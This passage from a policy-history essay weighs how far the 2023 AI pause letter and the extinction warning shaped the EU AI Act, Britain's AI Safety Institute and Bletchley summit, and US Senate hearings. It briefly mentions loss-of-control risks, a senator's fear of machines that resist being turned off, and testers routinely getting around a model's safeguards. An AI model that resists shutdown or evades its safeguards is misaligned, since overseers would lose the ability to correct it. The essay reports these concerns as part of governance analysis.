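President Biden's executive order on AI is a more likely source for the threshold than the Institute, whose staff had suggested training computation as a measure of a model's power in March 2023. The November figure of 10<sup>26</sup> was the one the order had used four weeks earlier. The final figure also differs from the 2023 letter's limit, since it is about half of GPT-4's estimated computation. The letter asked developers to stop training above its limit, while the EU allows a company to exceed its threshold if it meets its legal duties.

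All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts open-source models from some of this, unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate them, including through adversarial testing
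- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

### Which changes could belong to the letter

Most of the changes to the rules on general-purpose AI between 2021 and 2023 either predate the letter or have a more likely source.

| Change | When it appeared | More likely source than the letter |
|---|---|---|
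| Coverage of general-purpose AI | May 2022 in the Council, March 2023 in the Parliament | Predates the letter |
| Outside scrutiny of models | 14 March 2023 | Predates the letter |
| Separate duties for foundation models | April–May 2023 | ChatGPT and similar systems, according to the MEPs; the March proposals |
| Copyright disclosure | Late April 2023 | Bargaining between committee members |
| Compute threshold | November 2023 | US executive order |
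| Risks of losing control | December 2023 | Bletchley declaration and G7 code |

The Act would very probably have covered general-purpose AI without the letter. A 10% prior that the letter was necessary for this, combined with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for finding earlier drafts, gives a probability of about 1%. Even that may be too high, since the Council and the co-rapporteurs had already proposed such rules.

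There is a stronger case that the letter led to the separate duties for foundation models. The lead negotiators responded to it by name and promised such rules in the same document, and the committees approved them less than a month later. But the MEPs named another cause, and much of the material was already in their March proposals. It seems reasonable to put the probability that the letter was necessary for these duties at about 10%. It is much more likely that the letter prompted the MEPs to make their promise publicly and at that time.

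Its strongest remaining claim is that months of publicity about extreme risks, from the letter and the extinction warning, may have made it harder for governments to give in to France, Germany and Italy in November 2023. The drafts can't settle this because they show only what negotiators agreed to, not how they feared the public would react. Notes from the trilogues might, especially if a minister or an MEP cited either text as a reason for refusing to drop the rules.

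### From law to enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and its drafting reopened an argument about which risks matter most. In March 2025, members of the team that had negotiated the Act wrote to the commissioner in charge of technology. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objected that the latest draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary". Signatories still had to assess the risk of loss of control.

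Critics of the extinction warning had feared that talk of catastrophe would push more immediate harms off official agendas, and this draft seems to be an example. But companies had their own reasons for wanting fewer mandatory risks on the list, so the change can't simply be attributed to the warning.

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Dawn's *EU unveils recommendations to rein in powerful AI models* (2025) reports that European technology firms and some large American ones were pressing Brussels to slow down. The Commission kept the August date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service updated in October 2026, notes that following the code does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance. Only official technical standards can do that, and the Commission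 had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

Companies did win a delay to other parts of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. It did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms. The general-purpose rules, which the Commission left out of its 2021 proposal, therefore took effect more than two years before the high-risk rules, which were central to that proposal.

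The Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

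The AI Act does not pause frontier AI development. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that create fake nude images of real people. Training a powerful model is not one of them. Article 93 comes closest to the 2023 letter's demand by letting the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power applies to models on the market, whereas the letter called for a pause in training.

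How much the rules achieve will depend on a small office. Days before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. On 24 August, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

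## The UK taskforce and the Bletchley summit

While the EU was rewriting its AI law, the British government decided not to legislate on AI. It set up a taskforce, turned that into the world's first state institute for testing frontier models, and in November 2023 hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Anthony Aguirre counted the summit's declaration among the measures that had followed the 2023 letter. British ministers announced each step publicly, so the order of events around each text is fairly easy to check.

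### The order of events in 2023

| Date | Event | Stated purpose or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Government announces a taskforce on foundation models | Building British capability |
| 28 March | *The 2023 letter becomes public* | – |
| 24 April | Taskforce receives an initial £100 million | "Sovereign" capability, wider use of AI, safety |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Discussing safety measures and regulation |
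| 30 May | *The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction warning* | – |
| 7 June | Government announces a global summit | Agreeing on ways to evaluate and monitor the gravest risks |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce | Safety research before the summit |
| 7 September | Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce | Recognising its role in evaluating risk |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute | Testing new models |
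| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park | Shared understanding of frontier risks |

Ministers announced the taskforce 15 days before the letter became public, so the calls or warnings cannot have created it. A likelier source is *The UK Large Language Models Opportunity* (2022), in which the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised ministers, urged them to build "national and sovereign capability" in language models. The council argued that Britain would otherwise hand control of a strategic technology to foreign companies. The government later used the word "sovereign" for the taskforce's work. In a policy paper in spring 2023, the AI Council welcomed the taskforce and recalled its advice of December 2022.

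Adrian Joseph, a BT telecoms executive and council member, had told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and needed to invest in its own language models, Tech Monitor reported. The taskforce therefore began as a way for Britain to compete in the race that the letter's signatories wanted to interrupt.

### From capability to safety testing

The calls and warnings more plausibly changed what the taskforce did. Safety was already part of its job by 24 April, four weeks after the letter and five weeks before the extinction warning. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into infrastructure for foundation models and into buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". But Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented safety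 mainly as a way to build trust so that people and businesses would adopt AI.

By 18 June the emphasis had shifted to safety. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* called safety research "a key focus" for the coming months and reported that the leading companies had promised early or priority access to their models. Ministers told MPs in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the taskforce's new name, adopted in September, acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. But the same statement kept the taskforce's original purpose of strengthening British AI and finding uses for frontier models in public services.

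Hogarth, a technology investor, was the taskforce's clearest personal link to the 2023 letter. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), notes that he had signed it. He had also written that "We are not powerless to slow down this race". Ministers did not mention the letter or that remark when they announced his appointment, but praised his business experience and the annual report on AI that he had co-written since 2018. They may have chosen him because of his worries or despite them, but his signature did not disqualify him. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the letter and the extinction warning, joined the taskforce's advisory board.

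These appointments are only weak evidence that the letter changed the taskforce's purpose. A government that had already decided to study the dangers of AI would naturally recruit people who worried about them, and many of those people had signed the letter.

### What moved the Prime Minister

The most important event between April and June was probably the Downing Street meeting of 24 May, six days before the extinction warning appeared. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement issued that day, Sunak and the three company heads discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also agreed that the taskforce would work on approaches to AI safety. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* reported that this was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged an existential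 threat from AI.

Accounts of the meeting differ over who raised the danger and who thought of the summit. Sunak gave his version in 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of *Tools and Weapons*, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He recalled that the company heads had come to tell him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for the risks. He said he thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something about this," which led to the summit.

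TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives Sunak and the company heads almost the opposite roles. In that account, the company heads were talking politely about economic opportunities when Sunak surprised them by asking about the risks, and he invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning. Ritchie and colleagues, by contrast, report that the company heads argued that Britain could lead such a summit.

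TIME also reports, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that Sunak asked his visitors why they had signed a declaration comparing AI's dangers to pandemics and nuclear war. That describes the extinction warning, which the Center for AI Safety had not yet published. Sunak may have heard about it while the center was still collecting signatures, or the sources may have mixed up two conversations. If he did know about the warning early, it could have influenced him before it was published.

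None of these accounts is fully reliable. Sunak was speaking about three years after the event and had become an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. His story of responsible companies alerting a receptive prime minister suits both him and the companies. TIME's sources are anonymous, and at least one detail is hard to reconcile with the dates. The joint statement dates from the day itself but does not record who raised which subject. Still, all the accounts give the company heads a central part, and Sunak did not mention any open letter when Smith asked him what had inspired the summit.

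The strongest evidence for the extinction warning's influence is the UK government's 7 June announcement of the summit, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. It says that "Last week dozens of leading experts warned" that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons could, but does not mention the pause letter. A commentator on Inforrm, a media law blog, wrote that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action, but was inferring Sunak's motive from his change of position.

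The three company heads at the meeting also signed the warning, so Sunak heard much the same message from them twice within a week, first in private and then in public. This makes it nearly impossible to separate the warning's influence from that of the companies' direct access to him. The idea of a summit also predated both the meeting and the warning. A House of Lords committee had proposed in 2018 that London host a global AI summit, and in April 2023 the MEPs who answered that year's letter had also called for a summit.

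A rough calculation suggests that the summit would probably have happened without the extinction warning. It starts from a 10% prior that the warning was necessary for the summit. The government was perhaps twice as likely to cite the warning if it was necessary as if it was merely convenient, and this likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability to about 18%. TIME reported that planning had begun by 24 May. If such a report was 15% likely when the warning was necessary and 50% likely when it was not, the ratio is 0.3 and the probability falls to about 6%. But if Sunak had learned of the warning before planning began, the second ratio does not apply and the probability stays at about 18%. The warning did give ministers a reason they could state in one sentence, and it may have brought the announcement forward.

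The turn towards safety testing is harder to assess because the letter, the warning, the company heads and ChatGPT's rapid success all encouraged it. There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that, without the two texts, the taskforce would have remained mainly a project for building British AI. This is higher than the estimate for the summit because the taskforce's stated purpose changed after the letter and Hogarth had signed the letter. It is still well below even odds because the safety work was on record by 24 May and the companies had their own access to the Prime Minister.

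### Other reasons to host a summit

Sunak also had reasons that had little to do with the danger. In the June announcement, ministers wrote that leaving the EU allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely", and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened offices in London. They also welcomed a decision by Palantir, an American data company, to base its European AI work in Britain. In Washington that week, Sunak had to explain why America should listen to a "mid-sized" country, Verdict reported. A summit gave Britain a role that its market and AI industry were too small to provide.

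The government was also interested in investment. Two days after the meeting about existential threats, Sunak met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They discussed growth and making Britain a "science and technology superpower", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). Shortly before the summit, Clifford, a technology investor who represented Sunak in the preparations, wrote that British leadership on safety was already attracting talent and investment from the top AI companies. Both men could sincerely fear AI and also see a commercial advantage in Britain being known for safety.

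The New European, a newspaper hostile to the government, suggested another motive: Sunak expected to lose office and wanted a career in technology. His later jobs fit that theory but are weak evidence for it, because former prime ministers often advise large companies, and Microsoft and Anthropic would have been just as interested in a prime minister who genuinely cared about AI.

The warnings from the industry and from AI researchers explain the summit's focus on frontier risk better than national ambition does. Ambition explains why Britain wanted to host a summit, but one on growth or medical AI would also have brought company heads to London.

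### Aguirre's hope and the invitation to China

In September 2023 Aguirre told Axios that he was "pretty hopeful" that the British process was now the best bet for "slowing down" AI. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said that no single summit could change the world but that this one could help create an "institutional framework" for safety. The two men wanted different things from the summit, because a framework for testing models would not necessarily slow AI development.

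Aguirre also thought it "absolutely critical" for China to play a leading part, and his institute had encouraged Britain to invite it. Sunak told Smith that he had wrestled with the decision and discussed it with President Biden, the US secretary of state and the national security adviser. He concluded that rules for AI would eventually have to be global, and that China was the other superpower developing it. Hawks in his party objected, according to Ritchie and colleagues, but his team believed that an agreement without China would mean far less. The institute's encouragement is at best weak evidence that it influenced the decision, because Sunak had obvious diplomatic reasons and much closer advisers.

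### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and named misuse and loss of control as sources of danger. It listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as the areas of greatest concern.

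Sunak had pushed for that language. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported that he was pressing other governments to accept the words "catastrophic harm". The final text does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", though British officials wrote in a discussion paper for the summit that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI. The government's science office thought such a threat "highly unlikely", according to City AM's *No10*.

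Set beside the 2023 letter, the declaration accepts much of the diagnosis and almost none of the treatment.

| Subject | 2023 letter | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| More powerful models | Pause training for at least six months | No limit on training |
| Testing | Shared safety protocols that outside experts audit | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility", including for safety testing |
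| Regulation | New authorities, certification and liability | Each country's own risk-based policies, with a "pro-innovation" approach |
| Research | Public funding for safety research | An international network of safety research |
| If someone does not comply | Governments impose a moratorium | No penalty or binding duty |

The countries came closest to the letter's reasoning when they observed that AI was changing rapidly and investment was accelerating. The letter's signatories had concluded from this that developers should wait for safety work to catch up, whereas the governments decided to study the risks more urgently and left the speed of development to the companies.

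Alongside the declaration, the companies attending agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Seven of them, including OpenAI, Meta and Inflection, had published safety policies at Britain's request. The government also commissioned Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety. These steps changed the official agenda and, to a lesser extent, company behaviour, but all were based on the assumption that the next models would be built.

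British policy on binding rules hardly changed. In its March 2023 white paper, the government called specific regulation of foundation models "premature". In October, after both texts and seven months of debate, Sunak said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, complained that Sunak had told the public about risks that "could end our way of life" and then declined to act.

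Outside observers were kinder about the diplomacy. Before the summit, Gill noted criticism of its narrow guest list and "doom-laden" focus in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's cybersecurity agency, concluded in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* was more guarded, saying other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to leadership.

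### The AI Safety Institute

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists the institute's three functions as testing advanced AI, conducting basic safety research and helping governments and others share information. TIME reported that its £100 million budget was about ten times that of the American institute founded at the same time.

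The taskforce's access to models depended on the promise of "early or priority access" Sunak had obtained in May 2023, and nobody had settled what that meant. British officials first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then demand the same. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake, since they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

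Companies might still watch the tests on their own servers and adjust their models to pass, so the two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves. They also agreed that the testers would not type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the testers could ask it about a harmless virus that required similar skills, because a model that gave expert help with one could probably give it with the other.

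By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Gemini Ultra's training went well beyond GPT-4's, so it was the sort of model that the letter would have stopped. The institute found no significant new risks in it, according to two of TIME's sources, and Google released it.

In joint tests with its American counterpart, the institute found that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards on a version of Claude. But it often keeps its results secret and does not usually disclose whether companies have acted on them. It has no legal power to make them act. It also can't certify that a model is safe. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the science of testing was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks".

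Labour, which took power in July 2024, had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues noted that it had not introduced them by July 2025, and suggested that ministers may have feared losing investment, especially from America. In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated this as a retreat from safety. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described a "sharp turn" in British policy.

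The institute's testing changed less than those titles suggest. Before the change, it was already testing whether AI models could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, which are security problems. The new name fits less well with its original promise to study the whole range of risks, including bias and misinformation.

The institute continued testing models under its new name. *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026) reports that Anthropic submitted Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities, to the institute for evaluation in 2026. Elliott thinks the institute could become the world's leading "kitemarking service" for AI, a reference to the British quality mark on consumer goods. That would require the kind of assurance that Irving said the tests could not provide. The government still had no law to enforce the results, and Elliott writes that the Labour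 prime minister, Keir Starmer, had largely kept to Sunak's hands-off approach.

### How the later summits changed subject

Bletchley was the only summit in the series with frontier safety as its central subject. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit in May 2024, where governments issued a declaration that gave innovation and inclusivity the same weight as safety. China did not sign it. Sixteen companies made the safety commitments described earlier, and Bengio's group published the first version of its scientific report.

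France named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. China signed the declaration there, but the United States and Britain did not, although Britain had started the series of summits 15 months earlier. Sunak told Smith that Paris "felt like a slight change away from the agenda" of Bletchley, and linked the change to a new American administration that saw talk of safety as an obstacle to growth.

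India hosted the next summit in 2026, the first in the Global South. Sunak said it drew attention to what AI could do for health care, education and agriculture in poorer countries. He said he was "relatively relaxed" about each host choosing a different theme, because leaders and companies were at least still meeting. Aguirre had hoped for a process that would slow AI development, but by 2026 the summits were partly about how to spread AI faster.

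## The US Senate hearings of 2023

Asked what the 2023 letter had achieved, Max Tegmark cited Senate hearings and told Albergotti that politicians "suddenly feel so comfortable asking questions about this." His claim is easier to check than most because the Senate publishes word-for-word transcripts. But it could mean that the letter led senators to hold a hearing, led them to invite a witness, or only prompted a question.

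### The question on 16 May

On 16 May 2023 a Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the letter comes up only towards the end of nearly three hours of talk. After listing harms of AI such as lost jobs and manipulated elections, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium "on any further AI development", and asked whether they were right.

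Marcus replied that he had signed the letter and that Hawley had misdescribed it. He said the letter covered only systems like GPT-5 and asked for more research on safe AI.

| Speaker | On a pause | What they wanted instead |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, signatory | Took the letter "spiritually, not literally" | No release to 100 million people without outside review |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "The frame of the letter is wrong" | Audits and safety standards that models must pass |
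| Christina Montgomery, IBM | "Not sure how practical it is" | More work on ethics and safety protocols |
| Richard Blumenthal, Democratic chair | "The world won't wait" | "Safeguards and protections" |
| Cory Booker, Democrat | "Nobody's pausing" | Enforceable safety rules |

Altman objected that a fixed date can't show when it is safe to resume, and asked whether developers would pause for another six months after the first six. He expected that OpenAI would one day have to stop because it had found something it didn't understand, but said it had seen nothing like that yet. Later that year, companies based their conditional pause commitments on the same idea of stopping because of what they found. The letter's organisers did have an answer to Altman's objection, which was that developers should spend the six months writing safety protocols. Hawley put much the same point to Montgomery,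 who repeated that protocols should be a priority but doubted that a pause was practical.

The letter also gave a senator a reason to ask Altman whether he would stop. Altman testified under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, a period that ran to mid-November. He had said something similar in April, but not under oath and without giving a period.

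Nobody at the hearing argued for a pause, the letter's main demand. Marcus, who had signed the letter, had the best opportunity, since he was speaking to senators who could have legislated for one. Within minutes of the subject coming up, he agreed with Booker that a pause wasn't realistic. He said he had signed to call attention to the problems. This is consistent with what other signatories told Struckman and Kupiec the same spring.

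Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, had raised the letter before Hawley did. At an Armed Services hearing on military uses of AI in April, he described it to witnesses from the data company Palantir, the technology company Shift5 and the think tank RAND. *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense*, an article hostile to the letter, reports that people in the room thought a pause would be unwise.

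### Extinction but no pause on 25 July

The witnesses at the subcommittee's July hearing were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the letter, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of them mentioned the letter. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), only Blumenthal mentions a pause. While discussing how to train American workers, he noted that some experts had written in favour of pausing AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with too few law enforcers.

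Later Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do right away. Russell wanted a regulatory agency and a rule that systems be removed from the market if they behaved in certain unacceptable ways. Bengio wanted as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Amodei wanted compulsory testing and auditing, preferably by 2025 or 2026, because he expected that within two to three years AI would be able to help many more people carry out biological attacks. Russell and Bengio were the letter's two most prominent scientific signatories, but neither asked for a pause in his answer, although two of the six months the letter had proposed still remained.

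In a statement issued that day, *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023), the Future of Life Institute similarly implored Congress to regulate advanced AI immediately and offered five principles for doing so.

Some of these proposals could have restrained companies for longer than six months. Under Russell's recall rule, if a company's system helped terrorists build a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to withdraw the system until it could show that this would never happen again. He thought the threat of going out of business would force developers to understand their systems, or to redesign them until they could understand them. Bengio supported licences, and wanted governments to stop companies from releasing more large models that anyone could download and modify.

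Blumenthal's language also changed between May and July. At the May hearing he read out Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." Near the end of that hearing, Marcus observed that they had hardly discussed long-term risk. In July Blumenthal opened with fears of human extinction and of machines that resist being turned off.

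The extinction warning came out between the two hearings, and Blumenthal noted that many experts besides his three witnesses had spoken of an existential threat. The warning is more likely to have influenced him than the letter, which had already been public for seven weeks when he talked about jobs at the first hearing. But he also said that the written testimony had reinforced these fears. The July witnesses were far more worried about losing control of AI than Montgomery had been, so the choice of witnesses could explain much of the change.

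### Schumer's framework and closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, launched a separate effort in April 2023, within weeks of the letter, and had a preliminary framework by the end of June, according to Wikipedia's *A.I. Insight forums*. He called it the SAFE Innovation Framework. According to Fortune (2023), he wanted a bipartisan law within a year that would encourage rapid AI development while reducing AI's biggest risks. The letter may have hurried him, but its signatories had asked for the most powerful systems to be developed more slowly.

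Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings weren't enough, so he and three other senators, including Rounds, held nine closed forums between September and December. More than 60 senators came to the first, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, attended with Altman and the heads of Google, Meta and Microsoft. Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI, and said afterwards that "every single person raised their hands" (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Blumenthal had said in May that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", so the show of hands might mean little.

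Tegmark was one of 23 experts at the second forum, on 24 October, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. In his written statement, *AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023), he defended the pause but did not ask for a new one. He wanted to require independent audits and a licence before a company could release a highly capable general-purpose model. He also wanted registration of large training runs and large purchases of computing hardware, a central AI authority, liability for harm, and more public money for safety research.

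The authority would have refused to license "uncontrollable AI", at least until it was certain that sufficient protocols existed to control such systems. Tegmark wrote that people often call these systems superintelligence. Senators therefore received a version of the Statement on Superintelligence's demand two years before the statement appeared, as one condition in a proposed licensing scheme.

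Bengio and Russell attended the eighth forum, on 6 December, which was about "doomsday scenarios". Schumer began by giving each of the 17 participants 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they gave to human-level AI turning out disastrously or well. Russell rejected the question. He told Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, that doom was "a decision problem" and not something to forecast like the weather. He also noticed that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

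Miller lists AI regulators, risk thresholds and competition with China among the topics discussed, but not a pause. Someone may have raised one at the closed forum, but few senators would have heard it, since only two besides the hosts attended any part of the forum.

### How much the letter explains

The transcripts are strong evidence that the letter prompted questions from senators, as letters of this kind easily can. Rounds described the letter and asked about it, and Hawley later did the same, so Hurst's report that senators cited it in a hearing is correct. The transcripts are much weaker evidence that the letter caused the hearings.

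In May the subcommittee's leaders explained why they were holding the hearing. Blumenthal said that tools like ChatGPT had fascinated the public for months, and that Congress must not repeat its failure to regulate social media in time. Hawley said they couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". Neither gave the letter as a reason. There might be a 30% chance that both men would leave it out if it had been necessary for the hearing, and an 80% chance if it had not. That likelihood ratio of about 0.4 lowers the probability that the letter was necessary from a prior of 10% to about 4%.

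The Senate was also studying AI before the letter became public. Its Homeland Security Committee had held a hearing on the risks and opportunities of AI almost three weeks earlier, on 8 March. The Senate's AI caucus was formed before Rob Portman, one of its founders, left office that January.

The Senate held AI hearings in quick succession after the March letter. The one on 25 July was the Judiciary Committee's fifth of the year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). But many of the hearings were on subjects far from the letter's main concern. On the morning of Altman's testimony, another committee was discussing the government's own use of AI, and Senator Chris Coons was planning two hearings on patents and copyright. Senators were also reacting to ChatGPT, which they kept trying out and quoting, so the number of hearings does not show how much the letter contributed.

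Marcus probably wasn't invited because of the letter, though some other witnesses may have been. Blumenthal introduced him as a scientist and critic of current AI without mentioning his signature, and Hawley seemed not to know he had signed. Marcus testified that he had turned to policy in mid-February, after Microsoft kept its erratic Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, on the market. Bengio and Russell were eminent enough for the Senate to invite them without the letter, though it had helped make Bengio, an AI pioneer, known as a critic of the AI race.

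Tegmark's invitation is the most plausible example of the pause letter's influence. His institute had worked on AI policy since 2014, but by October 2023 he was best known for the letter, and he used his statement to explain it. It seems more likely than not that he would not have been invited to a 23-person forum on innovation if he had never organised the letter.

The institute also got a memorandum, dated the day before the May hearing, into the hearing's official record. Blumenthal submitted it along with nine other items. It takes up three pages, while a report from another advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, takes up more than 1,200. The memorandum's inclusion proves that the institute, like many organisations, had access to the subcommittee, but not that the memorandum changed any senator's position.

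### From a licensing framework to a roadmap

In early September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law, the most concrete product of the hearings. It would require developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To keep the licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The framework would also let people sue AI companies for harm, and would deny the companies the protection of Section 230, which shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post.

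In May 2023, Senator Blumenthal wanted a regulator with enough money and scientific expertise, because otherwise companies would "run circles around" it. Senator Hawley said that industries usually capture their regulators and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?"

Of the proposals at the hearings, licensing was the closest to the letter's requests for new authorities and certification, but the hearings suggest that it had a different source. Altman, who headed the company that was the letter's most obvious target, proposed licensing models above a certain level of capability in his opening statement on 16 May. Senator Lindsey Graham took up the idea, comparing AI companies to the operators of nuclear power plants, and Marcus agreed. In July Blumenthal put licensing first in a list of standards that he said built on the previous hearing. Altman had reasons to like licensing, since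 it lets a company continue and may burden smaller rivals more, though he told the senators that small companies should face lighter rules. Marcus warned that a badly designed system would "keep out the little players".

A licence would have allowed companies to train models more powerful than GPT-4 if they met its conditions. On 12 September, the senators discussed legislation with witnesses from Nvidia, Microsoft and Boston University. The main subjects were accountability, children's safety, national security, jobs and copyright, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023).

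Congress never enacted the framework. In May 2024 Schumer and his three co-hosts published a roadmap for AI policy instead of a bill. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation outside defence, and left Senate committees to write any laws. They asked the committees to work out when the government should require testing of the most powerful models before release. Altman, Marcus and Amodei had all recommended such testing a year earlier. The roadmap did not call for licensing or a pause.

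Senator Amy Klobuchar warned at the July hearing that if Congress didn't act soon, it could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction". That Congress ended on 3 January 2025 without passing a binding law on the safety of frontier models. Meanwhile, President Biden had acted without Congress, obtaining voluntary commitments from the companies and issuing an executive order.

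## The White House commitments and Executive Order 14110

While Congress debated, President Biden's administration called the heads of AI companies to the White House in May 2023 and obtained written safety promises from them in July. On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. The Future of Life Institute listed White House meetings among the developments since its letter, and Anthony Aguirre later added the order.

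### What the White House had before the letter

In October 2022 the White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of nonbinding principles on matters such as discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), cites both as earlier steps. The administration's work on AI therefore predated the letter, though neither of these earlier documents had special rules for frontier models.

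A few officials were already thinking about frontier models in terms of computing power. Ben Buchanan, later Biden's special adviser on AI, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he was convinced between 2018 and 2020 by research on "scaling laws", which showed that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation. He and several like-minded colleagues joined the White House in 2021 and spent two years putting export controls on advanced chips in place. The controls were aimed at China and did not limit American labs, but because of that work the White House had staff who knew how to write rules about computing power before ChatGPT existed.

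### The July commitments

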